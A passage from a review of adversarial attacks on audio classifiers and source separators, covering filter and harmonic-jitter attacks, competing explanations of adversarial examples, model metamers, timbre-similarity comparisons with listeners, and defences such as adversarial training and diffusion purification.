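where x′ᵢⱼ is the filtered spectrogram's value in band i and time frame j, L is the classifier's loss, α is the step size, and clip brings the gain back within its limits. Ordinary PGD on a spectrogram would move each cell separately. Here the program adds up the slopes for all the frames in a band and makes one decision, to turn the whole band up or down. It starts with all the gains at 1, not with random noise, and stops when the classifier makes a mistake or the steps run out.

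The published rule is only an approximation. A gain changes loud cells more than quiet ones, so the exact slope for hᵢ weights each term by the cell's original value. The rule omits this weight, so it may sometimes move a gain in the wrong direction.

Dettmer and colleagues attacked two networks, PaSST and CNN14. PaSST is the design that Kallinen and colleagues adapted to label stems, and CNN14 is a widely used convolutional network. The researchers trained five copies of each network on each of three datasets:

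- NSynth has 305,979 instrument samples at various pitches from commercial sample libraries. The networks had to name the instrument.
- ESC-50 has environmental sounds in 50 classes, such as animals and street noise.
- SpeechCommands has recordings of 35 spoken words.

The attacker could adjust only 128 numbers for PaSST and 64 for CNN14, compared with 320,000 in an attack on the waveform of a ten-second clip. Accuracy still fell substantially on all three datasets, and the researchers describe the networks as highly susceptible even at small values of ε. An ε of 0.1 limits the change in each band to less than half a decibel if the spectrogram holds energies, or just under one decibel if it holds amplitudes. An ε of 0.5 allows cuts of up to 3 dB or 6 dB, respectively.

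The gradient-based attack did better than a random search among filters within the same limits, by a statistically significant margin, for five of the six combinations of network and dataset. The exception was CNN14 on NSynth. Random filters may do about as much harm there, or the approximate rule may be a poor guide for that network. In either case, an attacker could find filters about as harmful without using gradients. But because a random search keeps the most harmful filter it finds, the result doesn't show how often CNN14 would fail with one randomly chosen microphone.

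The attack probably missed some failures. At ε = 1, it could have silenced the classifier's input by setting every gain to zero, but neither the gradients nor the random search found this filter reliably. The measured accuracies are therefore upper limits on the networks' accuracy against the worst possible filter.

The filters may not closely resemble ordinary recording conditions. Each band's gain can vary independently, so a filter may cut one narrow band and boost the next, whereas the response of most microphones and tone controls changes more smoothly across frequencies. Dettmer and colleagues suggest using fewer bands or choosing from filters that imitate particular devices and rooms.

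They published sound examples and report that small changes are not easily noticeable, but they left a listening study to future work. Nobody knows at what ε listeners would start to hear a difference, or at what ε they would name a different instrument. The second threshold matters particularly for NSynth, because at large ε people might make some of the same mistakes as the classifier.

The researchers also tried adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. They did this only with PaSST, training ten versions for each dataset with values of ε from 0.1 to 1 and attacking the network on every batch of training clips. Accuracy under attack improved on all three datasets, even after training with a small ε. The benefit shrank when the attack used a larger ε than the one used in training. Versions that resisted strong filters were slightly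 less accurate on unfiltered sound.

Training took up to ten times as long on the two larger datasets, NSynth and SpeechCommands. ESC-50 remained the easiest to attack, perhaps because it leaves only 1,200 clips for training. The researchers tested the trained networks with the same attack they used in training, so a better way of finding filters might remove part of the improvement.

### Voices with displaced harmonics

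A filter changes the strength of a sound's harmonics but not their frequencies. In *Harmonicity Plays a Critical Role in DNN Based Versus in Biologically-Inspired Monaural Speech Segregation*, Parikh, Kavalerov and colleagues (2022) instead changed the frequencies and kept the strengths the same, in speech given to two networks that separate people talking at the same time. The networks were Conv-TasNet, which Défossez and colleagues adapted to music, and DPT-Net, which uses transformers.

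The researchers moved each harmonic of a voice by a small random amount:

fₙ = n·f₀ + Jₙ·f₀, with Jₙ between −J and J

Here f₀ is the fundamental frequency and n is the harmonic number. With a jitter J of 3 percent and a fundamental of 100 Hz, every harmonic moves by up to 3 Hz. The tenth harmonic, normally at 1,000 Hz, falls between 997 and 1,003 Hz. Other properties of the speech stay the same, and the words remain easy to understand.

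On natural speech, Conv-TasNet improved the SDR by 15.4 dB over the unprocessed mixture. When both voices had 3 percent jitter, the improvement was only 0.7 dB. DPT-Net's improvement fell from 20.2 dB to 0.7 dB. The jitter was random, chosen without a search or the networks' gradients, yet it worked against two quite different networks, which computed noise seldom does. Applying it requires access to each voice before mixing, so a singer's producer could use the method on a song, but someone with only the finished mix would have to separate it first.

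Parikh and colleagues call a 3 percent jitter imperceptible but don't report a listening test. They also don't say whether the natural speech went through the same resynthesis program as the jittered speech, so resynthesis may account for part of the drop.

Experiments with artificial tones avoid that problem and show more directly what the networks rely on. Conv-TasNet could separate two alternating tones with complete sets of harmonics but failed when their harmonics had 20 percent jitter. In another test, one sound contained 200 and 600 Hz and the other 100, 300 and 500 Hz. Where they overlapped, the mixture contained 100, 200, 300, 500 and 600 Hz, which resembles a single sound with a 100 Hz fundamental. Conv-TasNet put this whole mixture in one output, separate from the parts where each sound played alone.

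Each of the two sounds in this test consists of odd multiples of its lowest frequency, although the researchers describe them as inharmonic. A clarinet has a fairly similar pattern, since its odd harmonics are stronger than its even ones. Conv-TasNet also failed when some tones had lost their fundamental and second harmonic, as can happen when a small loudspeaker removes the bass. It seems to need a nearly complete series of harmonics, so missing harmonics can be as harmful as displaced ones.

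Training on jittered speech didn't solve the problem. A Conv-TasNet trained only on voices with 30 percent jitter improved similar test mixtures by 10.6 dB, well short of the 15.3 dB that the ordinary version achieved on natural speech. It also did poorly on natural and slightly jittered speech. A version trained on both kinds learned to separate natural voices but still had difficulty with jittered ones. Parikh and colleagues suggest that a training set can't cover the countless ways harmonics can be out of line, whereas they can line up in only one way for each fundamental.

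People also have some trouble with inharmonic voices. In *Inharmonic speech reveals the role of harmonicity in the cocktail party problem*, Popham, Boebinger and colleagues (2018) found that displaced harmonics make individual frequencies stand out from a voice, and that listeners understand less when two such voices overlap. *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures of human selective listening* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which listeners recognised words about equally well in harmonic and inharmonic speech when one person spoke alone. With a second speaker in the background, recognition was modestly worse for inharmonic speech and much worse for whispered speech.

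These results suggest that people depend on aligned harmonics less than Conv-TasNet and DPT-Net do. The comparison is loose because the human studies counted recognised words, while Parikh and colleagues measured SDR. The 2026 study also tested a computer model of selective listening, and its performance on inharmonic speech got worse in broadly the same way as people's, so the collapse isn't inevitable for an artificial system.

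### Pianos, bells and detuned synthesisers

Many musical sounds are naturally inharmonic. Piano strings are stiff, which raises their upper frequencies:

fₙ = n·f₀·√(1 + B·n²)

B measures the string's stiffness, and 0.0004 is plausible for a string near the middle of the keyboard. At this value, the sixth frequency lies above its harmonic position by about 4 percent of the fundamental, and the tenth by about 20 percent. Both are displaced more than any harmonic in speech with 3 percent jitter.

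Separators may still work on pianos. The frequencies of a piano string follow a simple rule, unlike random jitter, and pianos are common in recorded music. A network can learn a few regular patterns more easily than the many irregular ones that Conv-TasNet handled poorly.

Bells are a harder case. The main frequencies of a typical church bell are close to 1, 2, 2.4, 3 and 4 times the lowest, so a bell might sound at 220, 440, 528, 660 and 880 Hz. All of these except 528 Hz are harmonics of 220 Hz. A separator that grouped sounds mainly by their harmonics might put the 528 Hz tone in the wrong stem, and training may not correct this because bells are rare in popular songs.

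Detuned synthesisers should cause less trouble. A common way to thicken a synthesiser's sound is to play the same note on two oscillators, say at 440 and 443 Hz. Each produces an ordinary harmonic series, and the two series lie 3 Hz apart at the fundamental, 6 Hz at the second harmonic and so on. A speech separator might separate them as two voices, but a music separator trained on pop songs can learn from many examples that they belong in the same stem.

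Music separators also have a different task from the networks that Parikh and colleagues tested, which separate two speakers. Pitch is an obvious clue for dividing two sounds of the same kind, but voices, drums, bass and other instruments differ in many other ways. Most drums have no harmonic series, and the "other" stem often contains whole chords. Harmonics probably matter most for telling a singer from a guitar or keyboard in the same range.

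The speech experiment could be adapted to test this directly. An experimenter would resynthesise the MUSDB18 vocal stems with several amounts of jitter, mix them with the original accompaniment and run a separator such as HT-Demucs or BS-RoFormer. Vocals resynthesised without jitter would show how much harm resynthesis does by itself, and listeners would have to confirm that the altered voices still sound like ordinary singing.

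## What the failures show about machine hearing

A classifier that labels a guitar "accordion" because of noise 40 dB below the music is unreliable. Prinz and Flexer drew a stronger conclusion, that their classifier's 83.5 percent accuracy had never measured instrument recognition in the first place. In steps, their argument is:

1. The perturbation does not change which instrument a listener hears.
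2. The perturbation changes the classifier's answer.
3. A classifier that identified instruments by what makes them sound as they do would not change its answer.
4. So the classifier relies on something else, and its test accuracy does not measure instrument recognition.

Prinz and Flexer call the "something else" a confounding factor and conclude that there is "no causal relation" between the instrument in a recording and the label the classifier returns.

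### What the attacks establish

The first step very probably holds, because it requires only that listeners would still name the same instrument, and noise this faint is very unlikely to make a gong sound like a harmonica.

The second step is a direct measurement, but only of faint changes chosen to fool the classifier. The attacks searched for such changes and found one for most recordings. This doesn't show that faint changes generally alter the classifier's answer, and white noise of similar loudness hardly did.

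Prinz and Flexer want a classifier that works on instrument sounds in general, including perturbed recordings. By that standard, the test accuracy of 83.5 percent is far too optimistic. But a test score estimates accuracy on recordings like the ones in the test, and noise computed to fool one network practically never occurs in those by chance. The attacks therefore don't undermine the score as an estimate of accuracy on other unaltered clips from the same source.

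### Real cues and unstable calculations

The weakest step is the claim that a classifier using the right cues would keep its answer. Suppose a classifier correctly measures attack time and brightness, which together add 3 to its score when the instrument is a violin and subtract 3 when it is a flute. Training has also left a useless term in the score, a weighted sum of all the samples in the clip. Ordinary music has no particular relation to the weights, so this term usually adds or subtracts only about 1 and rarely changes the label.

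An attacker who aligns a perturbation with the weights can shift the term by 4 at an SNR of 40 dB, which makes the classifier label most violins as flutes. Random noise of the same loudness shifts the term by about 0.01. The classifier therefore resists random noise but fails under attack, even though it gets nearly all its right answers from real timbre cues. Prinz and Flexer's results are consistent with this kind of classifier, but they would also be consistent with one that relied on a confound loud enough to survive white noise.

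Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced the same kind of failure in a real network. The network had to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones. The pixels varied slightly at random, and a tenth of the pictures had the wrong label. Pixel values ran from about −1 for black to +1 for white, and a simple classifier could have withstood changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A standard network trained on 10,000 pictures until it reproduced almost every label, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 were then enough to flip nearly all its answers.

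The only useful cue in these pictures is overall brightness, so the network must have used it. The network was still robust after one pass through the training pictures. Nakkiran attributes its later loss of robustness to having to fit isolated wrong labels among nearly identical pictures, which requires its output to change very steeply.

Prinz and Flexer's network may have had a milder form of this problem, since it was trained on the same 599 clips for 150 epochs. The labels were mostly reliable, however, and nobody has tested whether overfitting made the network vulnerable.

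### Predictive patterns that people don't notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes an explanation closer to Prinz and Flexer's. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can perceive it. Some of these patterns are so faint that a tiny perturbation can reverse them.

In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number. For a choice between two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is

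useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero

robustly useful if the average of the lowest y · f(x + δ), over all allowed perturbations δ, is also above zero

Suppose f measures faint bow noise, and averages +0.5 for violins (y = +1) and −0.5 for flutes (y = −1). The average of y · f(x) is 0.5, so the feature is useful. If an allowed perturbation can move f by 1 in either direction, the worst-case average is −0.5, so the feature is not robust. A classifier that depends on it will classify ordinary recordings correctly but get attacked ones wrong.

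To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. They altered each training picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it a chosen wrong class.
2. They relabelled the picture with that wrong class. A picture that people would call a dog might now carry the label "cat".
3. They trained a new network on these pictures alone, and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

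The new network labelled 63.3 percent of the test pictures correctly when the wrong training labels were random, and 43.7 percent when every picture of a given class received the same wrong label. Normal training gives 95.3 percent and guessing gives 10 percent. If the perturbations had exploited meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful. The 43.7 percent result is more convincing evidence of this, because in that version everything a person can see in the training pictures points to the wrong answer.

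Instrument recordings also contain predictive patterns that people can't perceive, such as the ultrasound that improved one classifier. Repeating the relabelling experiment with instrument sounds would show whether attacks on classifiers exploit such patterns, but nobody seems to have done this.

Even if they do, it doesn't follow that there is "no causal relation". Bow noise comes from the bow, so a classifier that used it would be recognising violins by a real effect of the instrument that listeners ignore. A hum from the studio where all the violins were recorded would be a confound. Both are useful features that a faint perturbation could reverse, and the relabelling experiment can't distinguish between them because its training and test pictures come from the same collection.

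Some of these patterns may also be easier for people to perceive than they seem. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, their accuracy was well above chance.

### Faults of a single network

Nakkiran also showed that an attack can work without such patterns. The attack pushed one network towards a wrong label while keeping ten similar networks on the right one. The pictures fooled the target network 98.6 percent of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these pictures, the network trained on them got only 2.5 percent of the ordinary test pictures right, because it had learned the wrong labels for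 what the pictures visibly showed.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can come from bugs, meaning faults in a particular network. But they claimed that fixing the bugs wouldn't be enough, because the fragile patterns would remain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that the original experiments tested how useful these patterns were only in networks trained on labelled pictures, and argues that a real feature should also be useful under other kinds of training.

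The right explanation seems to depend on the strength of the attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four more copies of an image classifier from different random starting points and checked whether pictures that fooled the original also affected the copies. If so, the perturbation had probably changed a pattern in the data that all the networks had learned; otherwise, it had probably exploited a bug.

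| Largest change to a pixel, on a scale of 255 | Accuracy under attack | Share of successful attacks that barely affected the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

"Barely" means that the copies' average output moved by less than a tenth of its typical difference between two unaltered pictures, one from each class. Most successful attacks exploited bugs at the smallest perturbation, but almost none did at the largest.

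Attacks on sound classifiers show a similar trend. In Subramanian and colleagues' experiments, louder perturbations transferred between networks far more often than quieter ones. Prinz and Flexer's perturbations were between these in loudness, and their attacks stopped at the first success, so many of them may have exploited bugs. This is only a guess, because the networks in the transfer experiments had different architectures and the louder attacks also aimed for higher confidence. Training a few more copies of Prinz and Flexer's small network and testing them on the altered clips would settle the question and take little compute.

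A third explanation is that a network may store more patterns than it has numbers to hold them, which is called superposition. Suppose it stores three patterns in two numbers, as three arrows on a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Because the arrows overlap, raising the first two patterns by 0.5 each lowers the reading for the third by 0.5, even though the third pattern itself hasn't changed. If the third pattern is brightness, an attacker can lower the network's brightness reading for a flute without making the sound duller. The classifier would then give the wrong answer even though it was using a real timbre cue.

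*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents experiments on toy networks and an image classifier as strong evidence that this overlap is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. The overlap explanation is compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training reduces overlap because the network drops its fragile patterns and has fewer left to store. Researchers haven't settled on one explanation, and nearly all the evidence comes from images.

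### Noise that a network hears as a word

An adversarial example sounds the same to people as the original but changes a network's output. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for the reverse, sounds that produce the same response in a network but that people hear as different. They call these sounds model metamers.

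The two sound networks had learned to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip. To make a metamer, a program recorded the activity that a spoken clip produced at one stage of a network. It then adjusted white noise by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. The researchers kept a metamer only if its activity matched the original clip's far more closely than random pairs of clips matched each other, and if the network still identified the original word.

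Twenty listeners then tried to identify the words from a list of 793. They did much worse with metamers from the networks' later stages, which sounded like noise. By those stages, the networks had discarded differences that people need to recognise speech. Other networks usually couldn't recognise the metamers either. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems specific to that network rather than common to machine hearing.

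Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, especially when the researchers perturbed a simulation of the inner ear's output instead of the waveform. But many metamers from late stages remained unrecognisable. Among the adversarially trained sound networks, a network's resistance to attack had no obvious relation to how recognisable its metamers were, so it is a poor measure of how closely the network's hearing resembles a person's.

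The metamers are better evidence than adversarial examples of a difference from human hearing, because they don't depend on finding a fragile point near a recording. But they don't show which cues the networks use on ordinary speech. A network might use much the same cues as people and never have learned to reject noise that happens to contain them. Feather and colleagues similarly point out that a network's representation can fail the metamer test and still exist in the brain, as long as the brain also uses other representations.

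These networks recognised words. Nobody appears to have made metamers for an instrument classifier, but the experiment would be simple to adapt. A program would turn noise into a sound that the classifier can't distinguish from a cello note, and listeners would try to name the instrument.

### Comparing networks with listeners

A more direct test of whether networks represent timbre is to compare them with people's judgements of it. *Assessing the Alignment of Audio Representations with Timbre Similarity Ratings* (Tian, Lattner and Saitis, 2025) collects 2,614 ratings of pairs of sounds from 21 datasets, including the one by McAdams and colleagues. The 334 sounds range from acoustic instruments to hybrids and synthesiser tones.

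One of the measures used by Tian and colleagues compares two sounds with a reference and checks whether the network and human listeners judge the same one to be closer. It leaves out cases where the listeners' two ratings were almost equal. Random guessing would agree with the listeners half the time. They found that mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, the simple description of the spectral envelope that the Soundpark recommender used, beat many trained networks.

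Braun and Finkelstein (2026), in *FM Synthesizer Audio-Parameter Shared Embeddings*, report scores on the same test:

| Representation | Agreement with listeners |
|---|---|
| CNN14, trained to tag all kinds of sounds | 61.4% |
| Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, no training | 68.7% |
| Three networks trained only on sounds from a Yamaha DX7 synthesiser | 68.1–71.3% |
| LAION-CLAP, trained to match sounds with captions | 70.8–71.8% |

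All of these scores are above chance, but CNN14, the design that Dettmer and colleagues attacked with filters, does worse than a formula that involves no learning. They are hard to judge in absolute terms because neither study reports how often one group of listeners would agree with another.

A low score also doesn't prove that a network lacks information about timbre. The test measures plain distances between embeddings, so every number counts equally, whether or not it describes timbre. A classifier's last layer can weight the numbers differently. When Tian and colleagues replaced the usual output of a CLAP network with averages and standard deviations from its inner layers, agreement with listeners rose clearly, so the network evidently contained more information about timbre than its output distances had shown.

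Networks do much worse at matching sounds to words for timbre. In *Do Joint Language-Audio Embeddings Encode Perceptual Timbre Semantics?*, Deng, Pardo and Pappas (2025) used recordings of 37 Chinese and 24 Western instruments. Thirty-four musically trained listeners had rated each one on 16 terms such as "bright" and "raspy". The researchers compared these ratings with how close four networks placed each recording to each word. LAION-CLAP did best, with an average correlation of only 0.117 across the 16 words. The other three networks averaged between −0.011 and 0.027.

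In a second experiment, Deng and colleagues took equaliser and reverberation settings that people associate with particular words and applied them at five strengths. In 78 percent of cases, the best network, MuQ-MuLan, placed the sound closer to the word as the effect got stronger. It did better with reverberation (88 percent) than with equalisation (68 percent), although equalisation changes the spectral envelope, one of the main cues to timbre.

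LAION-CLAP scored highest in both comparisons with listeners' ratings. Its scores were respectable for similarity between sounds but very poor for descriptive words. Part of its difficulty may therefore lie in connecting words to sounds, perhaps because captions usually name a sound's source and seldom describe its quality with words like "raspy".

*Predicting Timbre Traits for Interpretable Assessment of Musical Sound Synthesizers* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small network to predict people's ratings from another network's embeddings. The ratings cover 20 qualities of 34 instruments, but participants rated typical sounds they imagined, not recordings. A predictor could therefore do well by recognising the instrument and returning its average ratings, regardless of how a particular recording sounds.

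### Whether the argument applies to separators

The first two steps of Prinz and Flexer's argument apply fairly well to separators. In Takahashi and colleagues' listening test, people could barely distinguish the altered songs from the originals, but the separated vocals got much worse. For the third step, one would have to claim that a separator would have kept its stems intact if it divided a song by how its instruments sound.

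That claim is even weaker for separators than for classifiers. A separator estimates waveforms, and it can use pitch, timing, stereo position and the usual structure of pop songs as well as timbre. Its SDR can be a valid score even if it doesn't recognise a voice.

Separation errors are also harder to interpret than classification errors. A classifier that labels a drum "accordion" has clearly misidentified the sound. When a guitar leaks into the vocal stem, the network may have treated it as a voice or only let too much of the mixture through. The leaked guitar still sounds like a guitar, but this is little evidence of what the network has learned about guitars, since anything that filters the mixture would preserve their sound.

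A recording of a single instrument would give a clearer answer. An attacker could take a solo guitar piece and compute a faint perturbation that moves the whole guitar from the "other" stem to the vocal stem. This error would be much closer to a classifier's mistake, since the recording would contain no other source for the separator to confuse with the guitar. No such experiment seems to exist.

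The best evidence about which cues separators use comes from an experiment by Parikh and colleagues, who displaced harmonics instead of adding computed noise. However, they tested speech separators rather than music separators.

### How much follows

The attacks support three conclusions to very different degrees. The most modest is that the models are unstable, meaning some changes that hardly matter to listeners greatly alter the output. The experiments establish this for the instrument classifiers and music separators that researchers have attacked. Gradient attacks alone prove only this instability, because an unstable model can still use the right cues.

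Some models use different cues from people. The best evidence for this stronger conclusion comes from experiments that changed a known property of the sound, such as ultrasound, tempo, tuning or the alignment of harmonics. Whether it holds for Prinz and Flexer's own classifier is still unknown. They inferred a confounding factor without identifying one, and left the search to later work. There could well be one, because they split a single collection into training and test clips. If a contributor had uploaded several notes from the same session, the room or microphone could have helped the classifier identify the instrument.

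The evidence doesn't establish that the models have learned nothing about timbre. Several audio networks match listeners' judgements of timbre well above chance, and one trained only on synthesiser sounds does about as well as the best general models. Prinz and Flexer attacked a different network, so these results don't show what their classifier had learned. An experimenter could find out by changing the attack time or brightness of its test clips step by step and asking listeners to name the instruments in the same clips. If the listeners' answers changed but the classifier's labels didn't, the classifier would not be using the cues that define timbre for people.

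## Defences and how they are tested

A defence is any change that makes a model fail less often under attack, such as retraining the network or cleaning each recording before the network receives it. To judge a defence, one needs to know its accuracy under attack, the largest perturbation the attacker could use, and its accuracy on unaltered recordings. Accuracy on unaltered recordings matters because a useless classifier that gives every recording the same label would also be unaffected by any attack.

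A defence has to be tested against an attacker who knows about it. If a music service removes everything above 10,000 Hz, many existing perturbations will stop working, but an attacker who knows about the filter can include it in the gradient calculation and use lower frequencies. An attack redesigned for a particular defence is called adaptive.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that limiting the attacker's computing time makes little sense. A defence that only slows an attack from one second to ten doesn't make the model more robust. They also suggest running several attacks and counting an input as safe only if it survives all of them. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the clips, its accuracy is 50 percent under either attack alone but zero against an attacker who tries both.

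### Obfuscated gradients

If a defence makes the slopes of the loss useless, a gradient attack fails even though harmful perturbations still exist, and the model looks robust. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients and describe three causes:

- The slopes are missing or wrong. For example, rounding every sample to one of 256 levels gives a slope of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change usually rounds to the same level.
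- The slopes are random because the defence alters each input in a new random way.
- The slopes shrink to nothing or grow enormously on their way through a very long calculation. Something similar made the attack on the speech denoiser Full-SubNet+ unstable.

An attacker can usually work around defences that use rounding or random alterations. If the defence uses rounding, the attacker runs the complete model but calculates the gradients as if the rounding step had changed nothing, which is nearly true. If it uses random alterations, the attacker averages the gradients over many random draws.

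Athalye and colleagues tried such methods on nine image defences from a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six completely and one partly. One of the six randomly resized and padded each picture. Its designers had measured 32.8 percent accuracy under their strongest attack and believed it was impossible to compute an attack that covered all the random choices. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero by averaging gradients over random resizings and paddings.

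Several signs suggest that an attack has failed because the defence obfuscates gradients. A one-step attack may succeed more often than one with many steps, or a black-box attack more often than a white-box one. Random search may find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Raising the limit on the perturbation may not raise the success rate, or an attack with no limit may sometimes fail. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of these signs and still rely on obfuscated gradients.

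### Retraining genre classifiers in 2015

In *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015) ran an early test of a defence for music. They attacked networks that assign recordings to one of ten genres, then retrained the networks on altered recordings. One kind of network classified each 46-millisecond frame separately and averaged the results. The other was convolutional and processed 2.35 seconds at a time.

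The experiments used GTZAN and the Latin Music Database, a collection of 3,229 tracks. With a random split of GTZAN, one frame-based classifier reached 81 percent accuracy. Removing faulty files and keeping each artist's songs on one side of the split lowered its accuracy to 49 percent. Much of the original score therefore probably came from recognising artists or duplicate recordings.

The networks took spectrograms as input, so the attack made sure at every step that the altered spectrogram still matched a real sound:

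1. Adjust the magnitudes slightly to make the chosen wrong genre more probable, and set any negative magnitudes to zero.
2. Combine these magnitudes with the original recording's phase and convert the result to a waveform.
3. Compute the spectrogram of that waveform, so that overlapping frames agree with each other again.
4. If the result is too far from the original, shrink the change until it meets the SNR limit.
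5. Stop when the network is confident enough in the wrong genre, or after 100 steps.

The second and third steps are one round of the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which normally takes many rounds to find a waveform that fits a set of magnitudes. Kereliuk and colleagues found that one round was enough.

On GTZAN, the attack targeted a random genre for each clip and reduced accuracy from 49 percent to chance, at an average SNR of 23 dB. In another test, it could make the network classify each of ten songs as almost any of the ten genres. The average SNR was 34.5 dB when the network had to be at least 50 percent confident and 26.8 dB when the threshold was 90 percent. The researchers could hear the distortion but describe it as very minor, with the notes, words and instruments unchanged.

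The defence was to train new networks on altered spectrograms with the correct labels. The full attack was too slow to run throughout training, so a single gradient step replaced it. The new networks were then tested against the full attack, with practically no limit on loudness.

| Network, Latin Music Database | Accuracy on original clips | Accuracy under attack | Mean SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-based | 63% | 3% | 37.8 dB |
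| Frame-based, retrained | 55% | 6% | 36.5 dB |
| Convolutional | 63% | 21% | 9.6 dB |
| Convolutional, retrained | 56% | 21% | 9.7 dB |

Retrained networks scored seven or eight percentage points lower on original clips and at most three points higher under attack. Kereliuk and colleagues suggest that a network can't learn from a small number of adversarial examples because there are too many possible ones. A more likely explanation, given later results, is that the training attack was too weak. It took one step, while the test attack took many. The published training procedure also skips the conversion to valid audio, so the networks were trained on a different kind of perturbation from the one used in the test.

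The convolutional network's 21 percent isn't a reliable sign of robustness either. An attacker with no loudness limit could replace the whole song, so a good attack should succeed on every clip, and this one evidently got stuck on some.

### Training against stronger attacks

Mądry and colleagues made adversarial training much more effective by using PGD to create the training examples. They choose the network's parameters θ to minimise

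average over training examples of [ max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

At each step, adversarial training uses PGD to search for the most harmful perturbation δ within the limit, then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered example. It was one of the two defences that Athalye and colleagues could not break. Under attack, the network kept 47 percent accuracy on small photographs, while attacks with the same limit reduced the accuracy of several other defences to zero.

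Adversarial training has also worked on sound. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested it on one-second recordings of spoken digits. The attacker could change each sample by at most 0.002, which gives an SNR of about 34 dB for a recording with an average amplitude of 0.1. A 100-step attack reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 1 percent and an adversarially trained one's to 71 percent. The adversarially trained classifier still labelled every unaltered clip in the test correctly, but ten spoken digits are easier to tell apart than most sets of instruments. For instrument classifiers, the closest evidence is PaSST's improvement after training against filters.

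### Emotion ratings based on musical features

Hoedt and colleagues asked whether a network becomes more robust if it has to base its output on features that people understand. Their networks rated 360 film music excerpts on eight scales, including anger, tenderness and tension. They compared three designs:

- One network went straight from the spectrogram to the ratings.
- An interpretable network first estimated seven features, such as melodiousness, dissonance and rhythmic stability, and calculated the ratings as weighted sums of them. Its training included musicians' ratings of these features.
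- A control network had the same seven-number layer but no training on what the numbers should mean.

They also trained adversarial versions of the direct and control networks, using altered clips in every fifth pass through the data.

Before the attack, the ratings from the direct network had an average correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings. The control scored 0.70, the interpretable network 0.67, and the adversarially trained networks 0.67 and 0.66. All of them had an average error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

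The attack used up to 1,000 steps and changed each input value by at most 0.001, which gave a signal-to-noise ratio of about 32 to 37 dB. Errors grew most for the ordinary direct and control networks. They grew much less for the interpretable network, which did about as well as the adversarially trained ones without computing attacks during training. But altered clips could still push its ratings well outside the 0 to 1 scale.

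The control network makes it unlikely that the seven-number layer alone explains the difference. But the feature ratings came from a collection of 5,000 clips, so the interpretable network may have benefited from extra training data rather than from being interpretable. The difference from the ordinary networks was statistically significant, but the test seems to have treated 360 results as independent when they came from ten trained copies of each network rating the same 36 clips.

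The attack was also rather coarse. Each step was twice the limit, so the attack could only switch each value between +0.001 and −0.001. A finer search might do more damage, possibly to some networks more than others. Hoedt and colleagues tested only one task and one interpretable design, and they call for broader studies.

### Cleaning the recording first

Another approach is to remove or drown out the perturbation before the classifier receives the recording, by resampling or filtering the audio, rounding the samples to fewer levels, or adding noise. These methods take little computation and often work against an attacker who doesn't expect them. Wu and colleagues tested several of them against an attacker who anticipated this kind of defence.

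| Defence, spoken digits | Accuracy on original clips | Maximum-norm attack | L2 attack | Black-box attack with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Averaging neighbouring samples | 100% | 1% | 0% | 24% |
| Resampling to a lower rate | 99% | 1% | 0% | 16% |
| Removing high frequencies | 100% | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| Generative purification | 97% | 84% | 84% | 86% |

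The simple defences gave almost no protection. Rounding would probably do no better, since Athalye and colleagues defeated image defences that used reduced colour depth and JPEG compression by computing gradients as if those steps left the image unchanged.

For generative purification, Wu and colleagues add a little random noise to the recording, enough to cover the perturbation, and use a diffusion model to remove it. Their model normally takes 200 steps, but they ran only the last three. The best number of steps depends on the attack. Against a short attack limited to 0.002, one step gave 94 percent accuracy and ten steps gave 67 percent, because the extra noise also erased speech. When the limit was eight times higher, one step gave zero accuracy and five steps gave 69 percent.

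A purifier can seem robust because it was tested with a weak attack. PixelDefend, a purifier for images, kept 46 percent accuracy in its original tests, which did not attack the purifier and classifier together. When Athalye and colleagues did so, accuracy fell to 9 percent. Wu and colleagues ran a better test by calculating gradients through the whole diffusion process, and averaging the gradients over more random draws hardly helped the attack. Even so, other researchers usually attack a defence after its designers have tested it. The diffusion speech enhancer that Makarov and colleagues attacked also became easier to control once its random noise was fixed.

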